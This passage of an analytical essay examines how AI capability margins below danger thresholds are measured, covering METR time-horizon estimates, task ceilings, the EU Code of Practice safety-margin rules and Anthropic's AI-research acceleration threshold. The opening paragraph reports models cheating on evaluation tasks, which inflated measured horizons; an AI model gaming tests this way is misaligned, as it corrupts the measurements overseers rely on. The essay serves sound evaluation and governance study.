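Counting cheating as success multiplied the horizon by 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and by at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first figure in the table is below the 13 hours 25 minutes that METR had projected for April, and the other two are far above it. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

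METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In the 2025 report, the measurement was a check that the model was on trend. This time METR used the trend in place of a reliable measurement, so only the other scores could have shown an unexpected jump in ability. Those scores are evidence, but OpenAI supplied them, and nobody has converted them into a distance from a danger threshold.

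### A measure at its ceiling

Besides the cheating, measurement was difficult because there were few tasks left that the best models failed. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours". When it added the model to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to reach that range, and that METR gives no precise estimates there.

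The difference between 2 hours 42 minutes and 16 hours doesn't measure six months of progress, because the two models come from different companies and METR tested them on different sets of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, partly because the new tasks differed slightly in difficulty.

The equation for the curve shows why estimates become unstable near the ceiling. Rearranged, it gives h = t × odds^(1/β). Suppose the longest tasks in a set take 16 hours and β is 0.8. These are the horizons that different success rates on those tasks would imply:

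| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 60% | 27 hours |
| 70% | 46 hours |
| 80% | 91 hours |

If the set has only five such tasks, solving one more can raise the estimate from 27 hours to 91. The curve crosses 50% at a length where there are no tasks, so the crossing point depends on the curve's assumed shape and a handful of results. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model.

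In METR's post on modelling assumptions, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours but occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR replaced its results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. The easy failures had been flattening the fitted curve, and a steeper curve crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowered the same model's horizon to about 7 hours. METR found that estimates based on reasonable modelling choices generally stay inside the confidence intervals, but only because the intervals are so wide.

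The 2025 report had already come close to this limit. As a rough guide to the longest horizon its tasks could measure, METR calculated the horizon of a hypothetical model that matched the best result any model had achieved on each task. This was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. The projection of 13 hours 25 minutes lay between the two, so METR might not have been able to confirm that a model had reached it using the same tasks.

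Establishing a margin below a danger threshold requires an upper limit on what the model can do, but "at least 16 hours" is a lower limit. If the threshold were 20 hours, this result would mean that the margin is at most four hours and possibly zero.

Doublings of the time horizon are also not equally large steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. A projection that includes a model's quick progress through the easier range may overestimate how fast later models will improve.

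METR published an update on public models in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Such tasks leave models more room to improve before they reach the test's maximum score, but people have to score them, which brings back some of the subjectivity that automatic scoring avoids.

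### The margin in the EU Code of Practice

METR chose to allow for future growth and measurement error. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, promise to do something similar. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models. Under Measure 4.1, developers define measurable risk tiers for each serious risk. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must lie above what the model has reached.

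The developer then decides whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must suit the risk and take into account possible limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas. METR's 2025 report dealt with the first two:

| What the margin must take into account | Example in the Code | METR's treatment in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The source of the risk | Capabilities that improve after the assessment | Six-month projection with a 60-day head start |
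| The assessment | Tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the past accuracy of similar assessments | Checks of software, text limits and faulty tasks, and a warning that METR had made such projections for only eight months |
| The safeguards | People who get around them or switch them off | None, because the argument was that the model lacked the ability |

If a risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably will be soon, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to act before proceeding. The developer may have to restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and assess the risk again.

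Under Measure 7.2, the developer must explain its decision in a Model Report to the European AI Office. The report must give a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For METR's argument, these would include a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing power.

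The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, its unit or how to calculate it. Suppose a developer sets a tier at a horizon of 20 hours and measures 2 hours 42 minutes. Allowing for six months of growth with a four-month doubling time raises this to 7.6 hours. The developer also allows for a measurement that is too low by a factor of 2.2, as at the top of METR's interval, and for tests that missed another 40% of the model's ability. Multiplying by both factors gives 23 hours, which is above the tier. But the developer might argue that these two errors are independent and unlikely to reach their extremes together. Combining them with an ellipsoid on a logarithmic scale gives about 18 hours, which is below the tier. Both calculations include every uncertainty, and Measure 4.1 doesn't specify which one the developer should use.

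A fixed margin would be hard to defend, because the right margin depends on how fast capabilities are growing and how well the tests work. Without a fixed margin, the AI Office has to judge each one on the developer's reasoning. If the developer stated the doubling time, the error factors and how it combined them, the Office could at least repeat the calculation.

### Buffers and "cannot rule out"

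In 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had defined its margin in terms of *effective compute*, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic promised to test its models each time effective compute grew fourfold. It aimed for a sixfold *safety buffer*, so that its warning tests would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model was just below the trigger at one test, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still be at two-thirds of the dangerous level.

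The margin below a danger threshold allows for gains in a model's ability before anyone can react, much as a car's following distance allows for the driver's reaction time. It works only if developers can predict how ability grows with computation. A model can also improve after training when someone gives it better tools.

Anthropic's current policy has a different kind of threshold for automated AI research. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026 (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026), a model reaches the threshold when Anthropic's overall progress in capabilities is, or will be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans, by then, to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring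 everything that happens in its own AI development.

The margin below this threshold shrank within weeks. In August, Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi, traces the estimates that followed. Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for one model, and at about 1.7 in its documentation for a later one. In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company, which estimated the speed-up at 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

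Research at Anthropic may not have sped up that much in those weeks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher than 1.7 because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. A company that measures only its public models will therefore overestimate its margin. METR's 60-day head start was meant to cover this problem.

At an estimate of 1.9, the margin below the threshold is 0.1, but the interval extends 0.9 above the estimate. The ratio that reactor engineers use, margin divided by uncertainty, would be about 0.1. With so little margin, the decision depends on who has to prove what:

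| When extra protections start | Triggered by an estimate of 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8)? |
|---|---|
| When the whole interval is above 2 | No |
| When the best estimate is above 2 | No |
| Unless the whole interval is below 2 | Yes |

Developers have applied the last rule to other dangers. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although it had not established that the model crossed the threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in OpenAI's framework.

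A "cannot rule out" rule sometimes requires burdensome protections for a model that doesn't need them. But it gives developers a reason to measure well, since a narrower interval can let them avoid those protections. Under the first rule in the table, a developer with poor tests could postpone protections simply because it was uncertain.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true because a warning threshold is a rule boundary that a developer deliberately places some distance before the harm boundary. Once a model crosses it, the time for preparation has run out, but some margin remains before a catastrophe.

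### Different thresholds for the same danger

It is still unclear whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. In a filing for its stock market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but it warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the fastest earlier rate was really 20% higher, the speed-up is about 1.6 instead of 1.9. The benchmark scores behind the estimate also cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate general progress.

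Other organisations use different thresholds for automated AI research. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets its Critical level at either a research agent with superhuman ability or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, a pace sustained for several months.

| Organisation | What has to speed up | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| METR (2025 report) | Individual AI researchers | More than 10 times |
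| Anthropic (2026 policy) | Overall progress in capabilities | 2 times |
| OpenAI (2025 framework) | Time to produce a new generation of models | 5 times |

These are in different units, so their levels of caution can't be compared directly. Cotra offers a way to convert two of them. Progress in AI comes from more computation and better algorithms. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computation for experiments. In her simple model the two matter equally, so discoveries rise with the square root of the work, and researchers must get 4 to 9 times as much done (2² to 3²). She raises this to about 10 because each further discovery is harder.

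On this calculation, Anthropic's factor of 2 and METR's factor of 10 correspond to roughly the same situation, and OpenAI's threshold is much further away. Cotra stresses that her figure is very uncertain. Her figure is close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because they haven't seen most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts this arrangement with bank examination, which has much stricter standards of independence, and notes that METR's access depends on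 Anthropic's policies.

Several proposals would make thresholds easier to compare. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up their research. That would standardise the measurements without setting a limit. The EU Code requires every signatory to assess certain risks, but each developer defines its own tiers for them.

In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed starting from the harm instead. A company, or preferably a regulator, would set the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that limit. Companies would still base most decisions on capabilities, because estimates of risk are too unreliable to use directly. Developers with different tests could at least work to the same limit on harm. But if the regulator misjudged which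 capabilities are dangerous, every developer's margin would be wrong at once, just as the hydrogen findings cast doubt on the 2,200 °F limit for all reactors that use it.
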